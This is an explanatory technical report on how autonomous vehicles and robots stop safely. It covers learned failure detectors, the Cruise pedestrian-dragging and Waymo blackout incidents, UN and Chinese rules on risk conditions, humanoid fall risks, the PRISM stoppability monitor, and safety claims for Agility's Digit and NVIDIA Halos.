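Testers can shorten the work by causing failures deliberately. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours. At FoMo-FD's miss rate of 4.4%, the detector would miss about 44 mistakes per million hours, far above the limit of one. To meet the limit, it would have to miss fewer than one mistake in 1,000. By similar arithmetic, a tester could support that figure by staging about 3,000 failures and confirming that the detector catches every one, which is feasible in a well-equipped laboratory. But staged failures may be easier to recognise than those that happen in use.

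Engineers don't test a stop circuit for 3 million hours either, because they can calculate its failure rate from data on its parts. They can't do this for a neural network, because its mistakes come from what it learned and not from parts wearing out. Two copies of the same detector would make the same mistake on the same image. Kim and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence, and a conformal threshold provides statistical evidence. It can support a claim about 5% of runs, which is much weaker than a claim of one failure in a million hours.

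### Adding a detector above a certified layer

A learned detector doesn't have to meet this standard if the safety claim rests on another part of the system. Suppose a light curtain, a speed limit and a certified power cut already keep the risk to people acceptably low. The designer can add a detector that may request a stop but cannot cancel one or reset a latched stop. The certified layer still works if the detector misses a failure, and a false alarm loses the robot some time.

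*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) similarly lists runtime monitoring and physical fail-safes as separate defences. A detector that catches nine out of ten dropped parts is useful even if nobody can certify it, because a light curtain catches none of them. The detector can also trigger a milder response than an emergency stop, such as a ten-second pause that ends automatically. At 1.5 false alarms an hour, unnecessary pauses would take up only 15 seconds an hour. Such a pause must not override a certified stop, which should still hold until someone resets it.

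The detector developed by Ahmed and colleagues reports which of the policy's internal signals led to the alarm, and this could help in choosing the response. For example, it can distinguish between deciding too early to close the gripper and misjudging the position of a bowl. The robot might only need to try again after closing the gripper too early, but it might need to observe the table again after misjudging the bowl's position.

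This arrangement is safe only if an unnecessary stop is harmless. A walking humanoid, for example, needs a separate monitor that tracks whether it can stop without falling. The designer also has to avoid weakening the certified layer, for instance by raising the speed limit, because the detector has worked well so far.

The designer also should not count the detector as an independent channel without checking what it shares with the policy. SAFE uses the policy's internal signals, and FoMo-FD processes images with the same pretrained network as the policy it monitors. If that network cannot distinguish a transparent tube from its background, the policy may grasp in the wrong place and the detector may miss the error.

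An uncertified detector is hardest to justify when the certified layer does not cover the hazard at all. A speed limit and a light curtain, for example, cannot detect that a kitchen robot has put a plastic bowl on a hot stove. If the learned detector is the only component that can recognise the danger, people's safety depends on it, even if the safety documents state otherwise. The designer then has to show that the detector is reliable enough for that hazard or find a simpler protection, such as a stove that switches itself off when it overheats.

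## The Cruise dragging of 2023 and the Waymo stoppage of 2025: when stopping is not enough

In October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It should have stayed still, but it then pulled over with her trapped underneath. In December 2025, during a power cut in the same city, driverless taxis run by Alphabet's company Waymo stood waiting in the road when they should have moved, which added to the gridlock.

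A self-driving car that cannot continue its trip is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. Despite the name, nothing guarantees that the risk is as low as it could be, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

### From the first impact to the second stop

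Cruise (2024) published a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and an attached technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The table combines Exponent's figures with the timeline Koopman assembled from the two documents.

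| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | Woman enters the crosswalk and crosses the Cruise car's lane | Rises from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead | 18.4 mph |
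| −0.25 | Car sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 | First stop | 0 |
| 1.83 | Pull-over begins | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a second stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | Car comes to rest, 6 metres past the first stop | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries, according to Koopman's later paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

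Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her completely if it had sent the braking command when she landed in its lane, instead of half a second later. A human driver would probably have hit her too, because people need more than a second to react. But the car's first stop lasted only a twentieth of a second before it moved again. Exponent wrote that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

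### Rules that suited other situations

The car's planning software checked whether the woman or the Nissan would get in the car's way, but not whether they might collide with each other. This simplification is reasonable in most traffic, since a car can't act on every conflict between other road users. Here it meant that the car kept up its speed beside a person who was about to be thrown into its path.

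About a second after the Nissan hit the woman, the software lost track of her and from then on recognised her only intermittently. It still braked, though late, because it had a rule to stop for any occupied space ahead, even if it could not identify what was there.

After a collision, the software chose its next action based partly on which side of the car was hit. A car scraped along its side may be safer at the edge of the road, out of the way of traffic behind it. After a frontal collision with a person, the car should make an emergency stop and stay put. The software's estimate of the woman's position was inaccurate, partly because the car's body blocked the lidar's view of the area near the bumper. The software therefore recorded a side impact, and the car began to pull over. Exponent identifies this error as the root cause of the second movement.

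The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have stayed where it was instead of trying to pull over. But its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software kept looking for somewhere to stop. According to Koopman, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

The dragging ended because the software had a rule for mechanical trouble. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, a wheel slipped, and the software responded as it would to a faulty vehicle, by slowing the car to a stop, which took another three seconds.

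### What the car did not know

Better recognition of pedestrians would not have prevented the second movement, because Cruise's collision software already treated anything the car hit, other than vehicles and large objects, as a possible person. The software lacked that person's location after the collision, which it needed to determine whether the car could safely move again.

A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car had also been tracking a pedestrian a few feet away until seconds before the impact. A simple rule could have used that history without any new sensor. Under this rule, the car would stay where it was if a person had been close to it before a collision and the software could no longer locate them.

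Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any detected collision. Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the woman, and one of them later described seeing her thrown onto the hood. If the car had latched its first stop, as the robot cell does, the assistants could have kept it still. When emergency crews arrived, they asked for the car to be kept in place while they freed her.

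A car that waits in this way blocks a lane. Cruise's cars had already drawn heavy criticism for blocking streets and obstructing emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have encouraged the designers to have the cars clear the road quickly. The published reviews do not establish that motive. Even so, delaying traffic for a minute seems much less serious than moving a car with someone under it.

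California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the pull-over. On 2 November Cruise recalled 950 cars for a software update meant to keep them stationary after a collision of this kind. The update didn't give the cars a view of the space beneath them, but staying stationary didn't require that view as pulling over had.

### Three places to stop

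A car in trouble can stop in its lane, pull over, or continue to a safer place. Each choice depends on different facts.

| Choice | What the car needs to know | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | That traffic behind can stop, and that the car is not on a railway crossing or blocking an ambulance | Fast roads, tunnels, junctions |
| Pull over | Where the road edge is, that the space is free, and that nobody is beside or under the car | Wrong map, hidden person, damaged steering |
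| Continue to a safe place | All of this along the whole route, and that the fault will not get worse on the way | Failing brakes or sensors, injured passenger, blocked roads |

Stopping in lane needs the least information, so it is the natural choice for a car whose sensors are failing. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements for two variants, the straight stop and the in-lane stop, which are the simplest manoeuvres. They differ on a bend, where a car that brakes in a straight line leaves its lane.

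Cruise had its own ranking of five "degraded states". With a moderate fault, the car would pull over. With a partial loss of its main driving system, it would slow gradually while steering out of high-risk areas such as junctions. With a total loss, it would stop quickly in its lane. The ranking is sensible, but it measures only how well the car can still drive. Before the crash the car had no such fault, so by this measure it was fit to pull over. A car also needs a second check of whether moving is safe for the people around it.

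### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that videos showed multiple Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

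Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm its choice. On the day of the outage, so many cars asked at once that the answers came late. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This figure counts only successful crossings, so it does not show how often cars got stuck or for how long.

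A car that is stopped in the lane waiting for an answer blocks the driver behind it, even though it has not formally abandoned its trip.

Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Ars Technica's *Power outage paralyzes Waymo robotaxis when traffic lights go out* reports that the company announced the next day that it was resuming service. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo also promised a software update that would let the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", better emergency procedures, and new training for first responders.

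### How one cause stops a whole fleet

A remote team that copes easily on an ordinary day can fall far behind in a blackout. A fleet of 500 cars might have ten remote assistants who each take a minute per request, so together they can answer 600 an hour. If each car normally asks for help once every two hours, the team receives 250 requests an hour and answers them promptly.

In a blackout, each car might need help after every 15 minutes of driving. The assistants can still release only 600 cars an hour, or 150 every 15 minutes, so about 150 cars are moving at any moment. The other 350 are stopped in the road, and each waits about 35 minutes for help.

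Doubling the number of assistants would still leave 200 cars waiting. If each car needed to ask only once an hour, the original ten assistants could keep up. Waymo's update reduces the need to ask, but it also removes some checks that might have caught a mistake, such as pulling out in front of a driver who isn't going to stop. The company therefore needs evidence that its cars make good decisions at dark junctions without help.

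The cars in a fleet run the same software, so an event that makes one of them stop is likely to make many stop. This is a common-cause failure, except that every car may be doing what its designers intended. The usual safety argument for a cautious stop does not cover this case, because it is based on a single stopped car that blocks one lane while traffic goes round it.

If each of a junction's four approaches has a 1% chance of being blocked by a stalled robotaxi, and the stalls are independent, the chance that all four are blocked at once is one in 100 million. If a blackout raises the chance on each approach to 50%, the chance that all four are blocked rises to one in 16, even if the stalls during the blackout are independent of one another. People who never come near a robotaxi are also at risk, because an ambulance they need may be stuck in the same queue.

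Stalled robotaxis can also block each other, as some did in San Francisco, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

One remedy is a supervisor for the whole fleet. It could detect that dozens of cars have sent the same query within a few minutes, keep other cars out of the area, and send those already there to the kerb before the queue builds up. It would have to act early, since a car in gridlock cannot reach the kerb. It also could not depend entirely on the mobile network. After the blackout, Koopman told Insurance Journal that regulators should demand some proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could cut power and communications at once and damage roads, so each car would need its own safe response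 for when it gets no reply.

### The UN rules in late 2026

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules consist of two parallel texts, and approval did not bring either into force everywhere.

The first text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The UN notified them of the draft on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The draft counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it will not take effect before the end of January 2027. The other text is a global technical regulation for a different group of countries that includes the United States. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in this group is expected to start incorporating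 all or part of the regulation into national law, but can decline if it explains why.

The UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is more accurate than "minimal risk condition". *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that some systems may ask a person in the car to take over. If that person does not respond, the car must reach a mitigated risk condition by itself. Other systems must operate without such a person.

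According to a proposed guidance text summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how it should get there or where it should end up. The text calls for the car to be fully stopped with its parking brake on. Its examples include stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking space. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the engineering society, adds that a car leaving the conditions it was designed for must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules.

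This flexibility is reasonable because no single stopping place suits every emergency. But it means a car stopped across a dark junction could fit the description of the end state, so other duties have to rule that out. Consumer Reports (2026), commenting on the draft, lists preventing collisions and avoiding unreasonable disruption to traffic among those duties. The manufacturer has to justify its design in a safety case, a documented argument with evidence, and Consumer Reports wants someone independent to check it.

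Regulators may also receive few reports of unsafe stops. SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that manufacturers must report a car's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to. That requirement does not cover a car that reaches the condition in an unsafe place, or comes into conflict with other road users on the way. An injury like the one in San Francisco would presumably be reportable as a collision, but unsafe stops that cause no collision might not appear in the data at all, even if there were dozens of them.

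Negotiators were already discussing changes to the rules in October 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists a European Commission proposal for an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures and a British paper on possible requirements for a car whose expected remote support does not arrive. Both are directly relevant to the Waymo stoppage, but neither is part of the rules yet.

China's mandatory standard, published on 30 July 2026, is more specific about where to stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a car that still relies on a human fallback must aim for the roadside without obstructing traffic, but may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The system then stays off until someone restarts the vehicle, which is a form of latch. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. Like Cruise's ranking, its order of preferred stopping places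 depends on how badly the car has failed, so the manufacturer still has to deal separately with a working car that has a person underneath it.

### A robot holding a load

Factories face the same choice when a robot loses permission to move mid-task, perhaps because an operator has cancelled the job or a monitoring system has flagged the robot's control policy as unreliable. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues in *Physical AI Safety* that engineers should approve an exit state in advance, because stopping halfway through a physical action can create its own risks.

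The right exit depends on how far the robot has got. For an arm that takes hot castings out of a press and puts them in a cooling rack, an approved plan might look like this:

| When permission ends | Exit |
|---|---|
| Gripper empty, arm approaching the press | Stop and hold position |
| Gripper closed, casting still resting in the press | Open the gripper, back away and stop |
| Casting in the air | Lower it onto the nearest approved stand, then stop |
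| Casting halfway into the rack | Finish inserting it, then stop |

Some factories already have parts of such a plan. Gill-Lakhowal mentions the "fail positions" that valves take when they lose power, and two industry standards, PackML and ISA-88, that define operating states for machines and batch processes. Engineers still need to check that these cover every stage of the robot's task.

Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes between withdrawn permission and a fault or hazard. If nobody is in danger, the robot can spend five seconds putting the casting down. If a person steps up to the arm during that time, the protective stop takes over, and the gripper has to keep hold of the casting while the arm stands still. A gripper held shut by springs can do this without power.

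The reason permission was withdrawn also determines which program should carry out the exit. After a cancelled job, the policy could lower the casting. If the monitor detects a possible fault in the policy, a simple, separately tested program, like the backup controller in a Simplex design, should lower it instead. Either way, the exit needs a time limit. Otherwise, a robot that cannot find a free stand could keep moving indefinitely without permission. When the time runs out, the arm should stop where it is and hold the load.

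Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing the plan by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's behavior with the approved exit. Engineers should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors. However, random tests can miss short stages. If the gripper takes 0.2 seconds to close in a 20-second cycle, a random withdrawal has a 1% chance of falling within that stage, and testers would need about 300 tests for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. They should therefore also withdraw permission deliberately at each stage.

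## Stopping a humanoid robot that falls when power is cut

When power is cut, a factory arm's brakes hold it in place, but a walking humanoid falls and may land on the person the stop was meant to protect. Digit 5, a humanoid that the US company Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, weighs 284 pounds (129 kilograms), according to *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026). If its centre of mass dropped by 70 centimetres, the fall would release about 890 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from 9 metres. The robot is nearly six feet (1.8 metres) tall, so it could hit someone standing almost that far from its feet.

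Locking the joints with brakes would not prevent the fall, because a rigid biped stopped in mid-stride tips over. The supervisor therefore has to leave the power on and rely on the robot's balance software, which may be part of what has gone wrong. Ding and colleagues call this problem the "fail-passive gap", because machine safety standards assume that removing power leads to a safe state.

### Where the next foot has to land

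Whether a biped can stop at a given moment depends on its capture point, the spot on the floor where it would have to put its foot to come to rest. A common simplified model treats the robot as a single mass that moves at a constant height on top of a light leg. In this model, the capture point is ahead of the centre of mass by a distance

d = v × √(h / g)

where v is the walking speed, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. For a robot that walks at 0.5 metres per second with its centre of mass 0.6 metres above the floor, d is about 12 centimetres.

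A robot with both feet on the floor can often stop without another step, because its front foot already reaches beyond the capture point. While one foot is in the air, the robot can push only against the standing foot. If the toes of the standing foot are 10 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass, the capture point is about 2 centimetres beyond them, and the robot will tip forwards however hard its ankle pushes.

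The gap between the toes and the capture point then grows by a factor of about 2.7 every quarter of a second, from 6 centimetres after a quarter of a second to 18 after half a second and nearly 50 after three-quarters. The robot can still recover if its other foot lands soon enough and far enough forward. A robot that receives a stop command in mid-step therefore has to finish the step. Ding and colleagues conclude that designers must base the safety distance on this slower kind of stop.

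Braking harder can make the outcome worse, because an abrupt halt may disturb the robot's balance more than its controller can correct. Carrying a load in front of the robot also reduces its margin for staying balanced. Digit 5 can lift 50 pounds (23 kilograms), and holding that weight 40 centimetres in front of the robot's centre of mass would move the combined centre of mass about 6 centimetres forwards. That is more than half of the 10 centimetres between the centre of mass and the toes in the example above.

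### The Siemens cell and its time budget

The Siemens study used a G1 robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. It picked up a one-inch cube, carried it between two workstations along a conveyor and put it down. The conveyor enclosed most of the 3 by 1.5 metre workspace, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

A safety controller outside the robot sends the stop command by radio to a program on the robot, which instructs the balance policy to bring the robot to a standstill.

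The table expands the earlier time budget to show where each figure comes from and whether engineers can assess each stage with existing safety standards.

| Stage | Longest time | Origin of the figure | Existing standards apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain registers the person | 11 ms | Data sheet | Yes |
| Input module passes on the signal | 10 ms | Configured setting | Yes |
| Safety controller completes a cycle | 40 ms | Measurement | Yes |
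| Radio link carries the command | 39 ms normally, 192 ms at the timeout | Measurement; configured setting | Yes |
| Robot's computer receives it | 20 ms | Robot's log | No |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 1,000 ms | Synchronised video | No |

Ding and colleagues state a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, assuming the normal radio delay. The exact total is 1.12 seconds, or 1.27 seconds if the command takes as long as the timeout allows.

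The corresponding separation distances are 1.79 and 2.04 metres, without the allowance for reaching through the beams.

Both distances are longer than the cell's 1.5 metre side. With the light curtain at one end of the 3 metre side, the robot would have to stay in the farthest 1.2 metres of the cell, or 0.96 metres if the calculation includes the timeout. The designer could instead put the curtain about two metres outside the workspace, but the cell would then take up much more floor space.

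The curtain must be even farther away if the robot walks towards it. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot and the person would approach each other at 2.1 metres per second, and the required distance would rise to about 2.7 metres. Ding and colleagues limit this effect by restricting the robot's speed and where it walks. They use the calculated distance as a bound to help position the curtain and do not call it a certified separation.

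### Twelve stops without a fall

The researchers also tested what happens when the robot loses contact with the safety controller. They interrupted communication in four ways: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging the network cable, and stopping the safety controller's processor. They tried each method three times while the robot was moving. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling.

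Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* recounts that an earlier version of Digit had a safety controller outside the robot and would fall when communication failed. The G1 instead comes to a controlled stop when it loses the signal.

The slowest trial took about a tenth of a second longer than the time budget, which allows 1.19 seconds for a 192-millisecond timeout and a one-second stop. Rounding, or a stricter definition of standing still, might explain part of the difference. Otherwise, the robot can take about 1.1 seconds to stop, which would raise the worst case for someone crossing the light curtain to 1.37 seconds and the separation distance to 2.2 metres.

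Twelve stops in a row without a fall are compatible with a fall rate as high as 22%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. The same limit applies to Auto GCAS's twelve rescues. For any one of the four methods, which had three trials each, the limit is 63%. The trials could also have missed the most difficult part of a step. If the robot could not stop safely during 5% of each step, 12 stops at random moments would have a 54% chance of all missing that part.

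All four methods test the same response because each stops the robot from receiving valid messages. None of them disables the robot's own computer, which has to detect the loss of messages and keep the robot balanced. If that computer froze, the timeout check and balance control would probably stop at the same time.

Ding and colleagues had planned trials in which people cross the light curtain or press the emergency stop while the robot is walking or handling the cube. They report trial results only for lost communication, and leave several other measurements to later work:

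- how the stopping distance changes with walking speed
- how often the system halts needlessly
- how reliably it restarts after repeated stops
- how much packet loss the radio link can tolerate before the timeout triggers
- the failure rates of the actual sensors and controllers in the cell

They also have not settled which stop category the robot's halt belongs to. They tentatively compare it to category 1, but the classification depends on whether and when the power is cut. A robot that stands under power until someone resets it is closer to category 2, which the electrical standard does not allow for an emergency-stop button.

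### Why the robot's reaction has no PFH

The reference circuit from the industrial robot cell has a total PFH because it ends in two contactors, whose rate of dangerous failure can be measured. Manufacturers can operate many contactors until they wear out and count the dangerous failures.

The G1 uses a balance policy instead of the contactors, and nobody has established a comparable failure rate for it. The policy is Unitree's proprietary software, and its failures depend on the robot's posture and speed and on the floor. Ding and colleagues also do not know what share of the policy's faults a diagnostic check would detect, or how the policy reacts when a sensor drops out.

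The policy also has to keep balancing the robot after the stop. If a technician spends ten minutes clearing a jam next to the robot, it must stay standing the whole time.

The 12 trials are far too few to estimate the missing rate. If people triggered the light curtain once an hour and every fall counted as a dangerous failure, the robot would have to fall in fewer than one stop in a million to meet performance level d.

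For now, Ding and colleagues recommend limiting how often the robot has to stop, keeping its walking speed low enough for the balance policy to recover, and providing physical protection against falls. Physical protection is the most dependable of these measures, because a barrier or support frame still works when the policy fails.

### PRISM: predicting whether a stop will succeed

If stopping is safe from some states but not others, a supervisor could continuously check whether the robot can stop safely from its current state. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a method for training a neural network to do this. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, includes three of the four people who wrote the Siemens cell study.

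The network predicts whether a particular stopping program, the fallback controller, would succeed from the robot's current state. Success means the robot reaches an upright stance with its arms in a set position, without falling, hitting anything it shouldn't or exceeding its joint limits. The states from which the controller would succeed correspond to the recoverable states in a Simplex design, except that their boundary is learned from examples instead of calculated.

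Collecting the examples on a real robot would damage it, so the researchers used a simulator:

1. Record the robot's state at many moments while it does its normal work.
2. Place a simulated robot in one of these states and start the fallback controller.
3. Label the state "safe" if the robot reaches the final stance without trouble, and "unsafe" otherwise.
4. Train the network on the labelled states.

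States near the boundary between safe and unsafe are the most useful for training, but evenly spaced samples contain few of them. To collect more of them, PRISM first trains a network on three runs of the task. It then finds the kinds of state in which that network makes its largest errors, and samples new runs at close intervals in those states and at wide intervals elsewhere. After adding three more runs, it retrains the network and repeats the process.

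In simulation, the share of unsafe states that the network recognised rose from 70% at the start to 74% after five rounds and 88% after 17. The table compares PRISM with networks trained on evenly spaced samples. The task was to take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another area and release it.

| Test data and training method | Labelled states | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
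|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, PRISM, 54 runs | 7,339 | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Simulation, even spacing, 30 runs | 7,212 | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Simulation, even spacing, 54 runs | 12,564 | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| Real G1, PRISM, 33 runs | 4,099 | 94.1% | 70.0% |
| Real G1, even spacing, 20 runs | 4,169 | 88.7% | 82.2% |
| Real G1, even spacing, 33 runs | 6,820 | 93.3% | 77.3% |

PRISM nearly matched the largest simulated data set with about 40% fewer labelled states. It also outperformed the network with equally many states, but some of that improvement may come from the greater variety of runs, since PRISM used 54 instead of 30. On the real robot's data, PRISM detected slightly more unsafe states than even spacing over the same 33 runs, but it also misclassified more safe ones. A more cautious threshold might have had a similar effect on the network that used even spacing.

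The real-robot test used five runs that the network had not seen in training. The G1 did its normal work, and the researchers replayed its recorded states in the simulator to find out which were safe. The test did not compare the predictions with real emergency stops, so the 94.1% measures agreement with the simulator rather than how often a real robot stopped successfully.

Most of the unsafe states also involved collisions rather than falls. Sun and colleagues explain that the robot was typically standing in place when its upper body hit something during the stop. The fallback controller moves the arms to a set position without knowing where the conveyor is, so the risk was highest when the robot was picking up or putting down the object. During steady walking, the network mostly predicted a safe stop. The results are better evidence that the network can predict arm collisions than that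 it can recognise a step from which the robot will fall.

When the simulated floor had unusually high friction, the share of unsafe states the network recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. The feet no longer slipped slightly during a sudden stop, so the robot tended to trip over them. Changes to joint damping and motor settings made almost no difference. A factory might therefore need to retest the network after laying a new floor or giving the robot new soles.

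### Why a confidence score is not a guarantee

Sun and colleagues argue that their monitor can meet the requirements of SIL 2, because at its most cautious setting it recognised more than 99% of unsafe states in simulation. A miss rate below 1% would be low enough for a rarely used safety device, but a monitor that watches a working robot all day has to meet a limit on dangerous failures per hour. The standards also set requirements for the hardware and the development process, which an accuracy test does not address.

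The figure comes from one simulated task, and on data from the real robot the network missed 5.9% of unsafe states. The most cautious setting also flagged 38% of safe states as unsafe. Ding and colleagues are more careful in their later study, saying that such a monitor does not by itself support a certifiable failure rate.

The network's score is not a reliable probability either. Raising the alarm threshold from 0.47 to 0.57 increased the share of safe states it classified as safe from 62% to 99%, so more than a third of the safe states had scores between those two values. Most stops in the simulator clearly worked or clearly failed, so a well-calibrated network would have given most states a score close to 0 or 1.

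If the supervisor orders a stop only after the network predicts that the stop would fail, it acts too late. When the G1's arm is already inside the conveyor, withdrawing the arm before stopping would probably be safer. Sun and colleagues suggest adding such a recovery step and improving the fallback controller where the network predicts failures. They leave connecting the monitor to the robot's control for future work.

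PRISM could already help engineers redesign the task. Roughly a third of the states in the real robot's data were unsafe, meaning an emergency stop would often have caused a collision. Engineers could move the conveyor, change the path of the arms or choose a different final stance, then check whether the share of unsafe states drops.

### Agility's Digit: features, claims and certificates

Digit, made by Agility Robotics, is one of the few humanoids with a record of commercial work. Its third generation had only a remote emergency stop. In March 2025 Agility announced a category 1 stop. heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power until the robot has come to a gentle stop without falling. Agility also announced a dedicated safety controller on the robot and emergency-stop buttons on its body and on a wireless control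 pendant. A safety protocol on the robot's internal network carries the stop signals.

A safety controller on the robot does not depend on a radio link. It can intervene if the main controller makes a bad decision, and it can begin a controlled stop if the robot loses outside communication. But the legs still need working balance software during the stop.

A category 1 stop on a biped also needs a carefully chosen time limit. If the robot needs up to 2.8 seconds to halt and settle into a stable posture, a supervisor that cuts the power after 2 seconds will make it fall. With a limit of 3 seconds, a faulty policy could keep the robot walking at 0.5 metres per second for 1.5 metres before the power goes off and it falls. The industrial arm in the earlier example needed a delay of only 0.3 seconds, and its brakes could hold it in any position.

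Agility states that the safety controller provides functions at performance level d. That rating covers functions such as reading the emergency-stop button and issuing the stop, but it does not show that the robot will stay upright. In the same announcement, the company acknowledged that safety standards for balancing robots were still in development. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Agility proposed an international standard for such robots. Meanwhile, the robots already in service work behind physical barriers.

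Digit 5 is meant to work without those barriers. It detects people using cameras and learned software, backed up by a separate safety controller. Agility describes the robot's possible responses as "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). In a promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects.

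These are descriptions of a design, and the evidence for its safety is still incomplete. In an interview with McKinsey, *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility said of safe work near people that "we have solved it". NVIDIA, which supplies the computer Digit 5 uses to detect people, describes an inspection of Digit's safety software before final certification by an independent body. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) still described the robot as in development on 11 November. Selected customers are due to receive it in mid-2027, with wider deliveries expected late that year.

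The company also cites more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites. Even without a dangerous failure, those hours would support a claim of no better than one failure in about 22,000 hours, while performance level d requires fewer than one in a million hours. The hours also come from earlier models, which Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) says had to operate behind barriers. They are useful evidence about wear, software crashes and perhaps falls, but provide little evidence about how Digit 5 will respond to a person who steps out from behind a shelf.

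Agility is also adding safeguards outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a partnership with FORT Robotics that includes a handheld stop device and sensors elsewhere in the building. These sensors can detect a person before the robot can, which gives the robot more time to stop. But a failure in the shared system could stop many robots at once, much as the San Francisco blackout stopped Waymo's cars.

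### NVIDIA Halos as a platform for supervisors

Agility is building its detection system on Halos for Robotics, a set of computers and software that NVIDIA launched in June 2026. Wang (2026) wrote in *Nvidia targets robot safety as humanoids edge toward factory floors* that getting humanoids into factories depends on making them both smart enough to be useful and safe enough to work near people. Halos does these two jobs in separate parts of one computer module. The main processors run large neural networks, while a smaller "safety island", with its own power, clocks, inputs and outputs, can run the supervisor.

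NVIDIA has published a design that uses this arrangement with cameras mounted around a workplace:

1. Neural networks detect and track people and machines in the camera images.
2. A monitor checks whether the images are good enough to trust. It looks for blocked cameras, lost connections and conditions unlike those in the training data, such as dimmed lights.
3. Another program combines the reports from several cameras and discards those that arrive too late.
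4. A simple decision program on the safety island tells the robot to stop, change speed or continue.

The separation protects the decision program from a crash in the neural networks. But if the networks fail to detect a person and the image monitor finds nothing wrong, the decision program will run correctly but with false information.

The design can also switch off a machine's own safety sensors. In NVIDIA's example, an automated forklift moves slowly inside a lorry trailer because its safety sensors mistake the walls for obstacles. When the cameras show that the forklift is in the trailer and nobody is in the loading area, the supervisor switches off those sensors so that the forklift can work faster. It switches them back on if a person enters or a camera becomes unreliable.

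This gives the cameras a more dangerous role than the learned detectors discussed earlier, which could request a stop but not cancel one. Here, failing to detect a person removes a protection that might otherwise have worked. The inspection company TÜV Rheinland has examined the forklift concept, but a customer would still need evidence that the cameras detect people reliably in its own building.

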